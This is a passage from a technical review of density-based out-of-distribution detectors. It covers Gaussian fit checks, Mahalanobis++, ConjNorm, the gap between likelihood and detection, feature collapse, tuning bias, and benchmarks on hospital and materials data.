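| Assumption | What an engineer can test with ID data | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The family of distributions, such as one Gaussian per class | Whether held-out distances follow the predicted curve, and which family gives held-out data the highest likelihood | Whether a misfit harms detection |
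| One covariance shared by all classes | Whether the classes have similar variances and false-alarm rates | Which classes OOD inputs will resemble |
| The bandwidth or number of components | Which value gives held-out data the highest likelihood | Whether that value also separates OOD inputs best |
| An encoder that keeps the relevant differences | Whether the features respond to changes the engineer can simulate, such as blur | Differences that no ID image shows |
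| Where OOD data lie (spread uniformly, for a plain density threshold) | Nothing | Everything |

### Held-out distances and the chi-square curve

The most direct check of a Gaussian model uses the Mahalanobis distance. If the d features are Gaussian, the squared distances of new images from their class mean should follow a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. The engineer computes these squared distances for held-out images whose class is known and compares their histogram with the chi-square curve. Training images are unsuitable because fitting the model makes their average squared distance about d even if the features aren't Gaussian.

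The chi-square curve assumes that the mean and covariance are exact. If they come from n points, the squared distance of a new Gaussian point follows a rescaled F distribution instead:

(1 + 1/n) · d(n − 1)/(n − d) · F(d, n − d)

The F curve is close to the chi-square curve when n is far larger than d. Using the F curve keeps an engineer from mistaking estimation error for a non-Gaussian shape.

Comparing ID distances with the chi-square distribution can reveal even small departures from the Gaussian assumption. Suppose an encoder produces 768 Gaussian features but randomly stretches or shrinks each image's deviation from its class mean by about 10%. The average squared distance is still 768, and the chi-square distribution puts 95% of squared distances between 693 and 847. But the stretched images average about 920 and the shrunken ones about 616, so about 97% of the squared distances fall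 outside that range. Their standard deviation is four times what the Gaussian model predicts, which makes OOD images that are only moderately far away hard to distinguish from ID images.

Normality tests on single features would probably miss this. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 3 for a Gaussian and 3.12 for each feature in the example. With the 1,300 or so images of one ImageNet class, its sampling error is about 0.14, so a test would usually not reject normality. With all 1.28 million training images pooled, the sampling error is 0.004, and the same test would reject normality decisively. The result depends mostly on the number of images and doesn't show how much the departure from normality matters to the detector.

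Tests of Gaussianity that use all the features at once usually need an invertible covariance matrix, so they can't be run on a single ImageNet class, which has fewer training images than the 2,048 features. Plotting the data along a few random directions is always possible, but it is a weak check because each projection is a weighted sum of hundreds of features, and such sums tend to look Gaussian even when the features are not.

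### Feature lengths and the shared covariance

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) uses checks on ID data to explain why the Mahalanobis detector works on some networks and fails on others. SwinV2-B, an image transformer, classifies ImageNet more accurately than one version of ViT-B/16 (87.1% against 84.5%). Yet its Mahalanobis detector accepted as ID 58.2% of the images in NINCO, an OOD set cleaned of ImageNet objects, compared with 31.3% for the ViT.

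The first check is whether the feature vectors have the lengths expected of Gaussian data. If a class is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared length of its vectors should be close to tr Σ + ‖μ‖², with little variation when there are many features. Müller and Hein sampled features from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of the real training features. SwinV2-B's real features varied far more in length than the sampled ones, both between and within classes. The ViT's lengths were roughly as expected.

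To test the assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix, they computed how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance along a random direction, as a fraction of the shared variance, then squared this and averaged it over all directions and classes. A score of 0 means the covariances are identical. The calculation inverts only the shared matrix, so it works even when a class has fewer images than features. With 1,300 images per class, sampling noise adds only about 0.0015 to the score.

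Their fix was to rescale every feature vector to length 1 before estimating the means and covariance, and to do the same to new inputs. The table shows three networks before and after rescaling, with FPR95 averaged over five OOD sets and given in percent.

| Network | Covariance score | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 → 0.12 | 41.6 → 26.7 |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 0.24 → 0.15 | 39.8 → 32.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 25.7 → 28.3 |

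A score of 0.26 means that a class's variance typically differs from the shared variance by about 50%. The ViT's score of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about 22%, far more than sampling noise would produce. The shared covariance is therefore wrong for the ViT too, though not badly enough to ruin the detector.

Across 44 ImageNet networks, rescaling lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. The best existing method, relative Mahalanobis distance, averaged 41.8%. Rescaling helped on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the exceptions were ViTs trained with the same recipe as the ViT in the table. Their feature lengths were already well behaved, so the ID checks correctly indicated that rescaling was unnecessary. The third exception was a ResNet-50.

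The better Gaussian fit may not be the only reason rescaling helps. Before rescaling, longer vectors got more suspicious scores whether they came from ID or OOD images, so the SwinV2-B detector accepted many OOD images with short vectors. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the OOD vectors and got worse when they shortened them. Black or single-colour images tend to produce short vectors. The SwinV2-B detector failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images before rescaling and none afterwards. An engineer can't tell from ID data whether OOD vectors will be short, but can plot score against length for held-out ID images and treat a strong correlation as a warning.

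Another easy check is to count false alarms by class. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID test images, the rejected images came from 634 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes before rescaling and 728 afterwards. With about 50 test images per class, random false alarms would affect roughly 900 classes, so even the improved detector concentrates its false alarms in certain classes.

### A family wider than the Gaussian

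Another response to a poor Gaussian fit is to use a different family of distributions. *ConjNorm* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024) starts from a toy example with two clusters of points. When both clusters are Gaussian, scores from GEM, a detector that sums class Gaussians, closely follow the true density. When one cluster follows a Gamma distribution, which is skewed, the scores visibly deviate from the true density.

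Their replacement measures the distance from a feature vector z to a class mean μ as

D(z, μ) = ½‖z‖_q² + ½‖μ‖_q² − z · ∇(½‖μ‖_q²)

Here ‖z‖_q = (Σ|z_i|^q)^(1/q), ∇ is the gradient with respect to μ, and q = p/(p − 1) for a number p that the user picks. With p = 2, q is also 2 and D is half the squared Euclidean distance, which corresponds to a spherical Gaussian. Other values of p give distributions with other shapes. The score is the sum of exp(−D) over the classes, with each term divided by a normalising constant.

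Peng and colleagues estimate the normalizing constant from a random 10% of the training features. In theory the constant is an integral over the whole feature space, but their sample comes from the in-distribution data, so the average gives more weight to regions where that data is dense. The resulting score is useful but not strictly a density.

The table compares the methods by FPR95 in percent, averaged over six OOD sets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet.

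| ID data and network | GEM | Nearest neighbours | ConjNorm | Chosen p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | 29.6 | 17.4 | 13.9 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 49.3 | 41.5 | 28.3 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 59.0 | 54.7 | 26.5 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 59.4 | 45.3 | 37.0 | 1.8 |

These large gains over the Gaussians nearly vanish on near-OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, ConjNorm had an AUROC of 75.9% on a ResNet-50, and nearest neighbours had 75.6%.

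The gains are also weak evidence that a better model of the ID data improves detection, because Peng and colleagues didn't choose p by its fit to ID data. They searched values between 1 and 3 using Tiny-ImageNet as auxiliary OOD data, after removing images whose labels matched ID classes. The best value was above 2 for the CIFAR networks and below 2 for the ImageNet ones, and it differed between two networks trained on the same images. A user without suitable OOD data would have no obvious way to find the best p.

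### Does a better fit give better detection?

Held-out likelihood is the usual way to compare density families, bandwidths and numbers of components without OOD data. The average log-density of held-out ID data equals minus the entropy of the ID distribution, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution to the model. The entropy is the same for every model of the same features, so any difference in held-out likelihood between two models is a difference in fit. But the entropy is unknown, so there is no threshold for a good fit, and the best of several models may still fit poorly.

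On images, a model that fits the data worse can be better at detection. Zhang and colleagues found this with an undertrained Glow that they tested on celebrity faces. The model needed 3.67 bits per dimension on test samples, against 3.45 for the exact density, so its density for a whole image was too low by a factor of about 10²⁰³ on average. Its errors lowered the likelihood of the faces even more, which made them easier to detect.

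Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found the same conflict on network features. They fitted a Gaussian to the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class, then blended the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix. Each step worsened the fit to the ID data but improved detection. They also trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA images and found no strong link between a flow's likelihood on faces and its ability to detect CIFAR-10 images.

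Ding and colleagues reported the opposite for diffusion models trained on DINOv2 features of ImageNet. They trained many models with randomly chosen numbers of layers, learning rates and training lengths, and the models that needed fewer bits per dimension on held-out ID features also detected OOD images better. They present this as evidence that the conflict Zhang and colleagues found on images doesn't arise in feature space.

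A better density fit does not seem to guarantee better detection. The Gaussians on ResNet-50 features are a counterexample, as are the flows of Cook and colleagues, which detected OOD images less well after more training. The studies varied the fit in different ways. Ding and colleagues compared well-trained and poorly trained versions of one flexible model, on an encoder that already separates ID from OOD images well. A badly undertrained network is likely to be wrong everywhere, so more training would probably improve both fit and detection. Changing a Gaussian's covariance makes it more accurate in some directions and less accurate in others, and the directions that matter for the ID likelihood may not be the ones in which OOD images differ.

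A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how this happens. The ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data have mean 2 and the same variance. The detector uses a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean m. The table shows the loss in held-out log-likelihood relative to the exact model, and the AUROC for OOD data centred at 2 and at −2.

| Model mean m | Loss in log-likelihood | AUROC, OOD at 2 | AUROC, OOD at −2 |
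|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 91.9% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 91.9% |

The models with means −1 and 1 fit the ID data equally badly. On OOD data at 2, the model with mean −1 beats the exact model, while the model with mean 1 is no better than guessing. An engineer with only ID data can measure the loss of 0.5 but can't tell whether the error will help or hurt detection. Held-out likelihood is therefore useful for rejecting a clearly broken model but is a poor way to choose between models that fit about equally well.

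### What the encoder leaves out

Li and colleagues produced a simple case of feature collapse by training a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. The model classified 95% of test images correctly, but training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on dogs was 53.7%.

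To estimate how much of the failure is due to the encoder, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features, which no real detector could do. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16). Even this "oracle" couldn't cleanly separate ImageNet from the harder OOD sets. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside ImageNet, its AUROC stayed below 95% even with the largest DINOv2 encoder, which was trained on a vast collection of internet images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might do better than a linear one.

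Much of the remaining error came from features that don't distinguish the two datasets. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the ID and OOD features together, then recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever worked best for each OOD set. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. On the two ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle that better scoring could close.

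The best components to use depend on the OOD data. With ViT-S/16, the 32 components that worked well for ImageNet-OOD made detection much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to discount uninformative directions using only ID data. On ImageNet-OOD, they did little better than the plain Mahalanobis distance, or worse, except with the ResNets.

An engineer can test for the dog problem by leaving one class out, retraining the encoder on the others and checking whether the detector flags the missing class. Refitting only the density model would make the test too easy, because the original encoder has already learned to separate that class. Retraining a large network takes a lot of compute, and each trial covers only one kind of novelty.

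### Settings tuned on one OOD set

Many detectors have a setting that their designers chose using OOD data, such as ConjNorm's p or the number of neighbours k. Ding and colleagues had to do the same for their nearest-neighbour baseline. They picked k = 50 from ten candidates and warned that the best value may change with the dataset or encoder.

Tuning on sample OOD data can make a detector worse if the OOD inputs in deployment differ from the sample. In the one-dimensional example, an engineer who tuned the model's mean on OOD data at 2 would choose −1 over 0 and gain 6 points. If the OOD inputs in deployment were at −2 instead, the detector would fall to 50%, while the exact model would still score 85.5%.

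*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) tuned each detector on one OOD dataset and tested it on another, for 308 combinations of ID, tuning and test data. The most flexible detector was a network trained to separate ID images from the tuning set. It was nearly perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its accuracy fell to 68% when the OOD images came from a third dataset, where guessing gives 50%. Generally, the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the tuning set had the results that looked most inflated.

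A density detector may need OOD data only to set a threshold, but that doesn't make it accurate. The likelihood of a PixelCNN++ fitted to raw pixels did worse than guessing in some of these tests. The best detector on the larger images used a modified softmax probability and still averaged below 80%.

Shafaei and colleagues advise tuning on the most varied outliers available and choosing methods that are less likely to overfit to them. It also makes sense to exclude some kinds of OOD data from tuning and look at both the average and the worst result on them.

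### Building a test from the data at hand

An engineer often has realistic OOD examples without knowing it. Zadorozhny and colleagues describe how to find them in hospital records. A study usually has rules for which patients to include, so the excluded patients can serve as OOD test groups. These groups may differ in something fixed, such as age, or something that changes, such as treatment. If too few patients were excluded, the engineer can hold back a group from the training data, such as patients with a particular disease, and fit a new detector without them.

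One study tested detectors on records from an intensive care unit in Amsterdam, where a model predicts whether a patient will die or return after discharge. The ID data came from each patient's last day in the unit. The OOD groups included the same kinds of patients on earlier days, whose records should look less typical the further they are from discharge. An engineer can therefore check whether a detector's scores follow that order, as well as measure its detection rate. Five of the six detectors passed, and one built on a Gaussian process didn't.

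A normalizing flow, which is a density model, performed best of the six. It detected patients four to five days from discharge almost perfectly, and reached an AUROC of 97% to 98% on patients receiving drugs that support the heart or blood pressure and above 90% on patients with confirmed or suspected Covid-19. An autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis (a Gaussian model that keeps only a few directions of variation) all scored above 70% on Covid-19 patients. These are good results for models that need little compute, but they cover only groups that the hospital could identify in advance.

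Zadorozhny and colleagues also recommend checking the ID data. A detector can flag patients from a rare class as OOD because the training data contains few of them, so the engineer should monitor their likelihoods separately. Fitting one density per class doesn't solve this, because a new patient's class would have to be known before testing whether the patient is ID. Records that mix measurements with categories such as diagnosis codes also need care, because many density models assume continuous values.

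Finally, they suggest using SHAP, which divides a score among the input features, to see why the detector flagged a patient. Clinicians can then judge whether the features behind the most extreme scores make medical sense. The autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis were almost 30 times faster than the other detectors at scoring a patient and computing this explanation.

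## Why evaluations leave density-based detectors out

Comparisons on images often include no flow, kernel estimator or other flexible density model, unlike the tests on hospital data by Zadorozhny and colleagues. Evaluators seldom explain why, so the stated reasons come mostly from surveys and papers that propose new detectors.

### The stated reasons

Yang and colleagues end their account of density-based OOD detection by saying that generative models "can be prohibitively challenging to train and optimize" and that their performance "can often lag behind the classification-based approaches". In the same passage, they also describe fitting a Gaussian to each class, and they make neither complaint about that method.

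Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, similarly write that likelihood ratios and ensembles of density models "tend to be computationally expensive and often fall behind classification-based methods in performance". They took their families of methods from Yang and colleagues and ran no experiments, so they are probably repeating the same judgement. Their survey also describes a likelihood ratio that needs very little extra computation. Someone who has fine-tuned a language model on ID text already has both the fine-tuned and the original model, and can score a new text by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

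Peng and colleagues write that density-based methods "have rarely been studied", "primarily because of the complexities involved in estimating" the normalising constant. This constant is an integral, and for most density shapes nobody can compute it exactly in hundreds of dimensions.

The normalizing constant is hard to compute for the new families that Peng and colleagues want to use, but not for most density-based detectors. A Gaussian's constant has a formula, and kernel estimators and flows integrate to one by construction. If all classes share the same constant, it also doesn't affect how the detector ranks inputs.

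Whether density-based detectors are rarely studied depends on which methods are counted as density-based. In their comparison of post-hoc detectors, Peng and colleagues classify the Mahalanobis distance as a distance-based method. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists 17 works under density-based OOD detection and nine under distance-based, and it includes the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues in both categories.

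*Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) compares six ways of scoring inputs on large image collections and omits some generative methods "because of convergence difficulty and instability during training". The three works it cites there use generative models to make artificial OOD images that help train a classifier. The instability is that of generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other and don't give an input a density, so the quoted reason is not evidence against density-based detectors.

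The last reason is that images "make direct distribution estimation challenging", as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) puts it. The paper builds monitors for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It reduces each image to its brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, then fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values in a bounded range, to each property. The monitor flags an image if any property falls in the extremes of its distribution, for example the outer 1%. If the four properties varied independently, the 1% setting would flag about 3.9% of normal images.

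This detector is density-based, with one density for each of its four features, much like the per-channel estimators of Erdil and colleagues. Dario and colleagues say they chose this simple method over more complex multi-dimensional ones to illustrate the principle.

Dario and colleagues also exclude the Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours from OOD monitoring. Both use the network's features, so an alarm could mean that the input is unusual or that the network has processed an ordinary input incorrectly. Dario and colleagues call such detectors out-of-model-scope monitors and want researchers to judge them by whether they catch wrong predictions. This distinction is sensible for a safety engineer, but it is about a detector's purpose rather than how well density estimation works.

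### What the benchmarks contain

*OpenOOD*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, puts 35 methods from OOD detection and neighbouring fields into one codebase. The paper names no normalizing flow, autoregressive model or kernel density estimator among them. It does name the Mahalanobis detector, nearest neighbours, ViM and PatchCore, which stores the features of normal images and searches them for the closest match, so a good part of the density-based family is included under other names.

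The introduction to *OpenOOD* says that density-based methods "also achieve good performance". The paper states that it prioritised methods with open-source code, which would not rule out a KDE, since standard statistics libraries include one. The amount of training required can't have been the criterion either, because the codebase includes ensembles of several networks, as well as detectors that require training the classifier in a special way.

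Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, extended the comparison to nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and found no single winner across datasets.

The formal definition of OOD in *OpenOOD v1.5* is an odd match for this choice of methods. It counts a distribution as OOD only if nearly all its probability lies in a region where the ID distribution has none. The narrow Gaussian inside a wide one in Zhang and Wischik's example would not count as OOD. Under this definition, the exact ID density would be a nearly perfect detector because it would be zero for almost every OOD input, but it is difficult to estimate in practice.

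Benchmarks on medical records are more likely to include explicit density models, perhaps because a record has far fewer values than an image. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) tests seven density models alongside 17 post-hoc detectors on two public collections of intensive-care patients. One of the seven is the local outlier factor, which counts as a distance method in other benchmarks.

Other papers also differ in what they call density-based. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) names density-based methods as one of five post-hoc types but puts Müller and Hein's version of the Mahalanobis detector under distance. *SABRE* (2026), on choosing a detector with a limited budget, calls some of the detectors that use feature geometry density-based and reports that these "are the ones that survive the domain shift we study". The feature-geometry detectors it describes are the Mahalanobis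 distance and its relative version. An evaluator who took "density-based" to mean generative models could therefore leave out all generative models and still include the detectors that survived.

### Fifteen detectors on materials data

MOOD, by Yu and colleagues, is the benchmark that tests density-based detectors most directly. It uses graph neural networks, which treat a crystal as a network of atoms and predict one of its physical properties. The five tasks are refractive index, shear modulus, bulk modulus, the formation energy of perovskites (a family of crystals) and phonon frequency, which describes how the atoms vibrate. Yu and colleagues trained four network designs for each task and fitted the detectors to the 64 to 256 features from the second-to-last layer.

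They made OOD data by dividing each dataset in two with a simple rule. Six rules concern composition, such as whether a material contains oxygen, and nine concern structure, such as whether the crystal is cubic. The larger group became the ID data and the smaller one the OOD data. Five tasks, four networks and 15 rules give 300 combinations, and 264 remained after they removed those with fewer than 50 OOD materials. They trained each network three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

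These networks predict numbers rather than classes, so the Mahalanobis detector could not fit a Gaussian to each class. It instead used a Gaussian mixture with 1 to 128 components, the number chosen by the Bayesian information criterion. The KDE used Scott's rule to set its bandwidth, and the flow was a RealNVP trained for 200 passes through the data. The table gives the mean AUROC, in percent, for nine of the 15 detectors and for a linear probe. The probe is a classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD features and tested on held-out features, so its AUROC measures how well a linear boundary can separate the two.

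| Detector | Family in MOOD | Mean AUROC | Settings above 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the closest training point | distance | 53.1 | 13.5% |
| Local outlier factor | distance | 52.6 | 13.1% |
| Normalizing flow | density | 52.0 | 9.0% |
| KDE | density | 51.8 | 10.2% |
| Gaussian mixture | density | 51.3 | 8.5% |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 20 | distance | 51.2 | 10.4% |
| Kernel PCA | density | 51.2 | 9.0% |
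| Isolation forest | isolation | 50.2 | 7.4% |
| One-class support vector machine | boundary | 49.6 | 7.4% |
| Linear probe | supervised | 54.3 | 16.4% |

All the detectors performed close to chance on this benchmark. The flow and the KDE did slightly better than nearest neighbours with k = 20, so these results don't justify keeping nearest neighbours and dropping the other two.

The cosine score, which performed best, is a nearest-neighbour method. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two points is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the highest similarity belongs to the closest point. The first and sixth rows therefore differ only in how many neighbours they use, one or 20. That setting changed the mean AUROC by 1.9 points, more than the 1.3-point gap between the best detector and the KDE.

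Yu and colleagues use the probe to test whether the detector or the encoder limits performance. They call a task method-bottlenecked if the probe's mean AUROC is at least 55% and at least 5 points above the average detector's, because the features then contain information that the detectors miss. If the probe's mean AUROC is below 55%, they call the task encoder-bottlenecked, because the features contain little information that a better detector could use.

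| Task | Linear probe | Average detector | Best detector | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 59.9 | 52.2 | 56.9 | method |
| Shear modulus | 60.0 | 52.4 | 56.0 | method |
| Bulk modulus | 49.4 | 50.4 | 50.5 | encoder |
| Perovskite formation energy | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 | encoder |
| Phonon frequency | 49.9 | 50.2 | 50.6 | encoder |

The encoder label is the better supported of the two. A small neural network probe agreed closely with the linear probe, so a curved boundary didn't help. When Yu and colleagues shuffled the ID and OOD labels to see what chance alone would produce, at most one of the 52 phonon settings was significant at the 1% level. The labels also held for all four network designs.

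The result is still surprising because the networks receive the type of every atom as input. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict bulk modulus from coarse quantities such as density and average bond stiffness, and therefore discards the details of composition. The ID and OOD materials often differed substantially in composition, so the difference disappeared inside the network.

The method label is less certain because it depends on comparing the probe with the average of 15 detectors, whereas an engineer would use one. Against the cosine score, the probe's lead shrinks to 3.1 points for refractive index and 4.0 for shear modulus, and neither task would keep the label, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Even on these two tasks, the probe beat chance at the 1% level in only 32 of 116 settings. In some of those 32, the probe came close to 100% while the cosine score stayed between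 50% and 60%, so a better detector could make a large difference there.

Some of the OOD materials may not have needed detecting. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network predicted the OOD materials at least as accurately as the ID ones. In the other 153, detection improved as the ratio of OOD to ID error grew. On a fitted line, AUROC rose with each doubling of the ratio by about 18 points for the cosine score and about 9 for the Gaussian mixture. Calculating the ratio requires the true properties of the OOD materials, so nobody can use it to decide in advance whether a detector will work.

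The phonon task also has few materials for fitting a density with a full covariance of up to 256 features. At most about 1,100 of its 1,265 materials remain for training after the split. But the probe found no signal on this task either, so estimation error can't be the main reason for the poor scores.

MOOD's main conclusion, that detectors developed for images don't transfer to these networks, would have been the same without density models, but Yu and colleagues could only know this because they ran the density models.

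### Do the reasons hold?

The compute needed to train density models of pixels was a fair objection to them. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) says that researchers long considered density modelling infeasible for images and audio, and that autoregressive models and flows have brought significant progress. Another option is to model a network's internal features. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) notes that the density of these features is often simpler to estimate than that of the data, and cites work from 2018 and 2019 that estimated it with Gaussians and a flow.

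By 2025, Ding and colleagues could train a diffusion model on ImageNet features in minutes, although Järve and colleagues needed hours. All the detectors in MOOD ran on ordinary processors. With the features Yu and colleagues published, running one more detector through the whole benchmark takes less than an hour of processor time. Computing time can still justify leaving out a pixel model of large photographs, but it can't justify leaving out a Gaussian, and it is a weak reason to leave out a small flow on features.

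Researchers who want a density ratio may not need a generative model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) proposes estimating the ratio with a binary classifier. The hard part is then choosing the data that stand in for OOD inputs.

A better objection is that ID data alone may not be enough to choose the best training length for a flow or bandwidth for a KDE. However, nearest neighbours and the method of Peng and colleagues also have settings to tune.

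*OpenOOD v1.5* reserves some OOD images for tuning, including 1,000 from Tiny-ImageNet for the CIFAR tests and 1,763 from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet tests. Their classes don't overlap with the test classes, but the test sets include other images from the same two collections. This gives a detector tuned on the reserved images an advantage over a density model fitted only to ID data, so a fair comparison would tune both or neither.

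The same paper points out that several earlier research groups, including Lee and colleagues, chose their settings using the test data. Old results can therefore make a density-based detector look better than it is, as well as worse.

Restrictive assumptions are a poor reason to leave out density models while keeping the Mahalanobis distance. Valdenegro-Toro objects that the form of the density is often unknown, but that applies to any fitted family, including the Gaussians behind the standard Mahalanobis detector. A mixture with separate covariances assumes less than those Gaussians, and a KDE assumes less still. These less restrictive models have other problems, mainly estimation error, which would be a better reason to leave them out.

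The strongest argument for leaving density-based detectors out is their weak past results. Plain likelihoods can fail badly when computed on pixels, and the 2025 results for diffusion models on features are mixed. Someone choosing a detector for a standard image classifier can reasonably expect that a diffusion model won't beat nearest neighbours by enough to justify the effort.

That expectation doesn't apply to simple density-based detectors, such as the single Gaussian that did well in Barkley and colleagues' tests. It also comes almost entirely from results on images. On hospital records, the flow was the best of the six detectors.

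### When omission is fair and when it biases a comparison

An evaluation can fairly leave out density models when they are irrelevant to its question or can't be fitted. A study of which classifier output makes the best score doesn't need one. An engineer who has a trained network but not its training data can use the softmax or energy score, but can't fit a density to ID features. A demonstration such as the landing monitor can also use one simple method, as long as it doesn't rank that method against untested ones.

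Leaving detectors out of a comparison biases it when the conclusion covers more than the detectors tested. A paper that compares a new score only with output-based methods can show that the score beats those methods, but not that it is the best way to detect OOD inputs. A tool that picks a detector from a fixed list has the same problem, because it can never pick one that isn't on the list.

The way benchmarks sort their test data is another source of bias. For ImageNet, *OpenOOD v1.5* labels OOD datasets as near or far according to how well existing detectors did on them, because the 1,000 classes are too varied to sort by meaning. If those detectors share a weakness, the datasets that expose it are labeled near-OOD. Even if a density model could easily detect these datasets as OOD, that wouldn't affect the label unless the model was one of the detectors tested.

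The choice of what counts as OOD can also favour one family of detectors. In the "full-spectrum" tests of *OpenOOD v1.5*, a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID, so a detector that flags blur scores worse. In Bhuyan's tests, blurred images were OOD, and a diffusion model on ResNet-50 features did better than nearest neighbours at catching corrupted images. That sensitivity would lower its score in the full-spectrum tests.

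Including a badly configured density model can mislead readers more than omitting it. In the comparison by Järve and colleagues, the KDE's settings probably explain most of its gap to nearest neighbours, but a reader who saw only the KDE's scores might conclude that kernel estimators don't work.

An evaluation that omits density-based detectors should list the models it left out and explain why. If the reason is time or memory, it should report how much of each the omitted models would need on the same hardware. If the reason is tuning, it should report which data the included detectors were tuned on. It should also specify whether it counts the Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours as density-based, since a reader can't otherwise tell whether it excluded those methods or only generative models.

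Much of the problem on network features would go away if evaluations included a Gaussian model with a shared covariance, run on both the original and the length-1 features, and nearest neighbours on the length-1 features. Neither needs a graphics card once the features exist. Publishing the features also helps, because other researchers can then add any missing detectors. Yu and colleagues released theirs as a download of about 3.7 GB.
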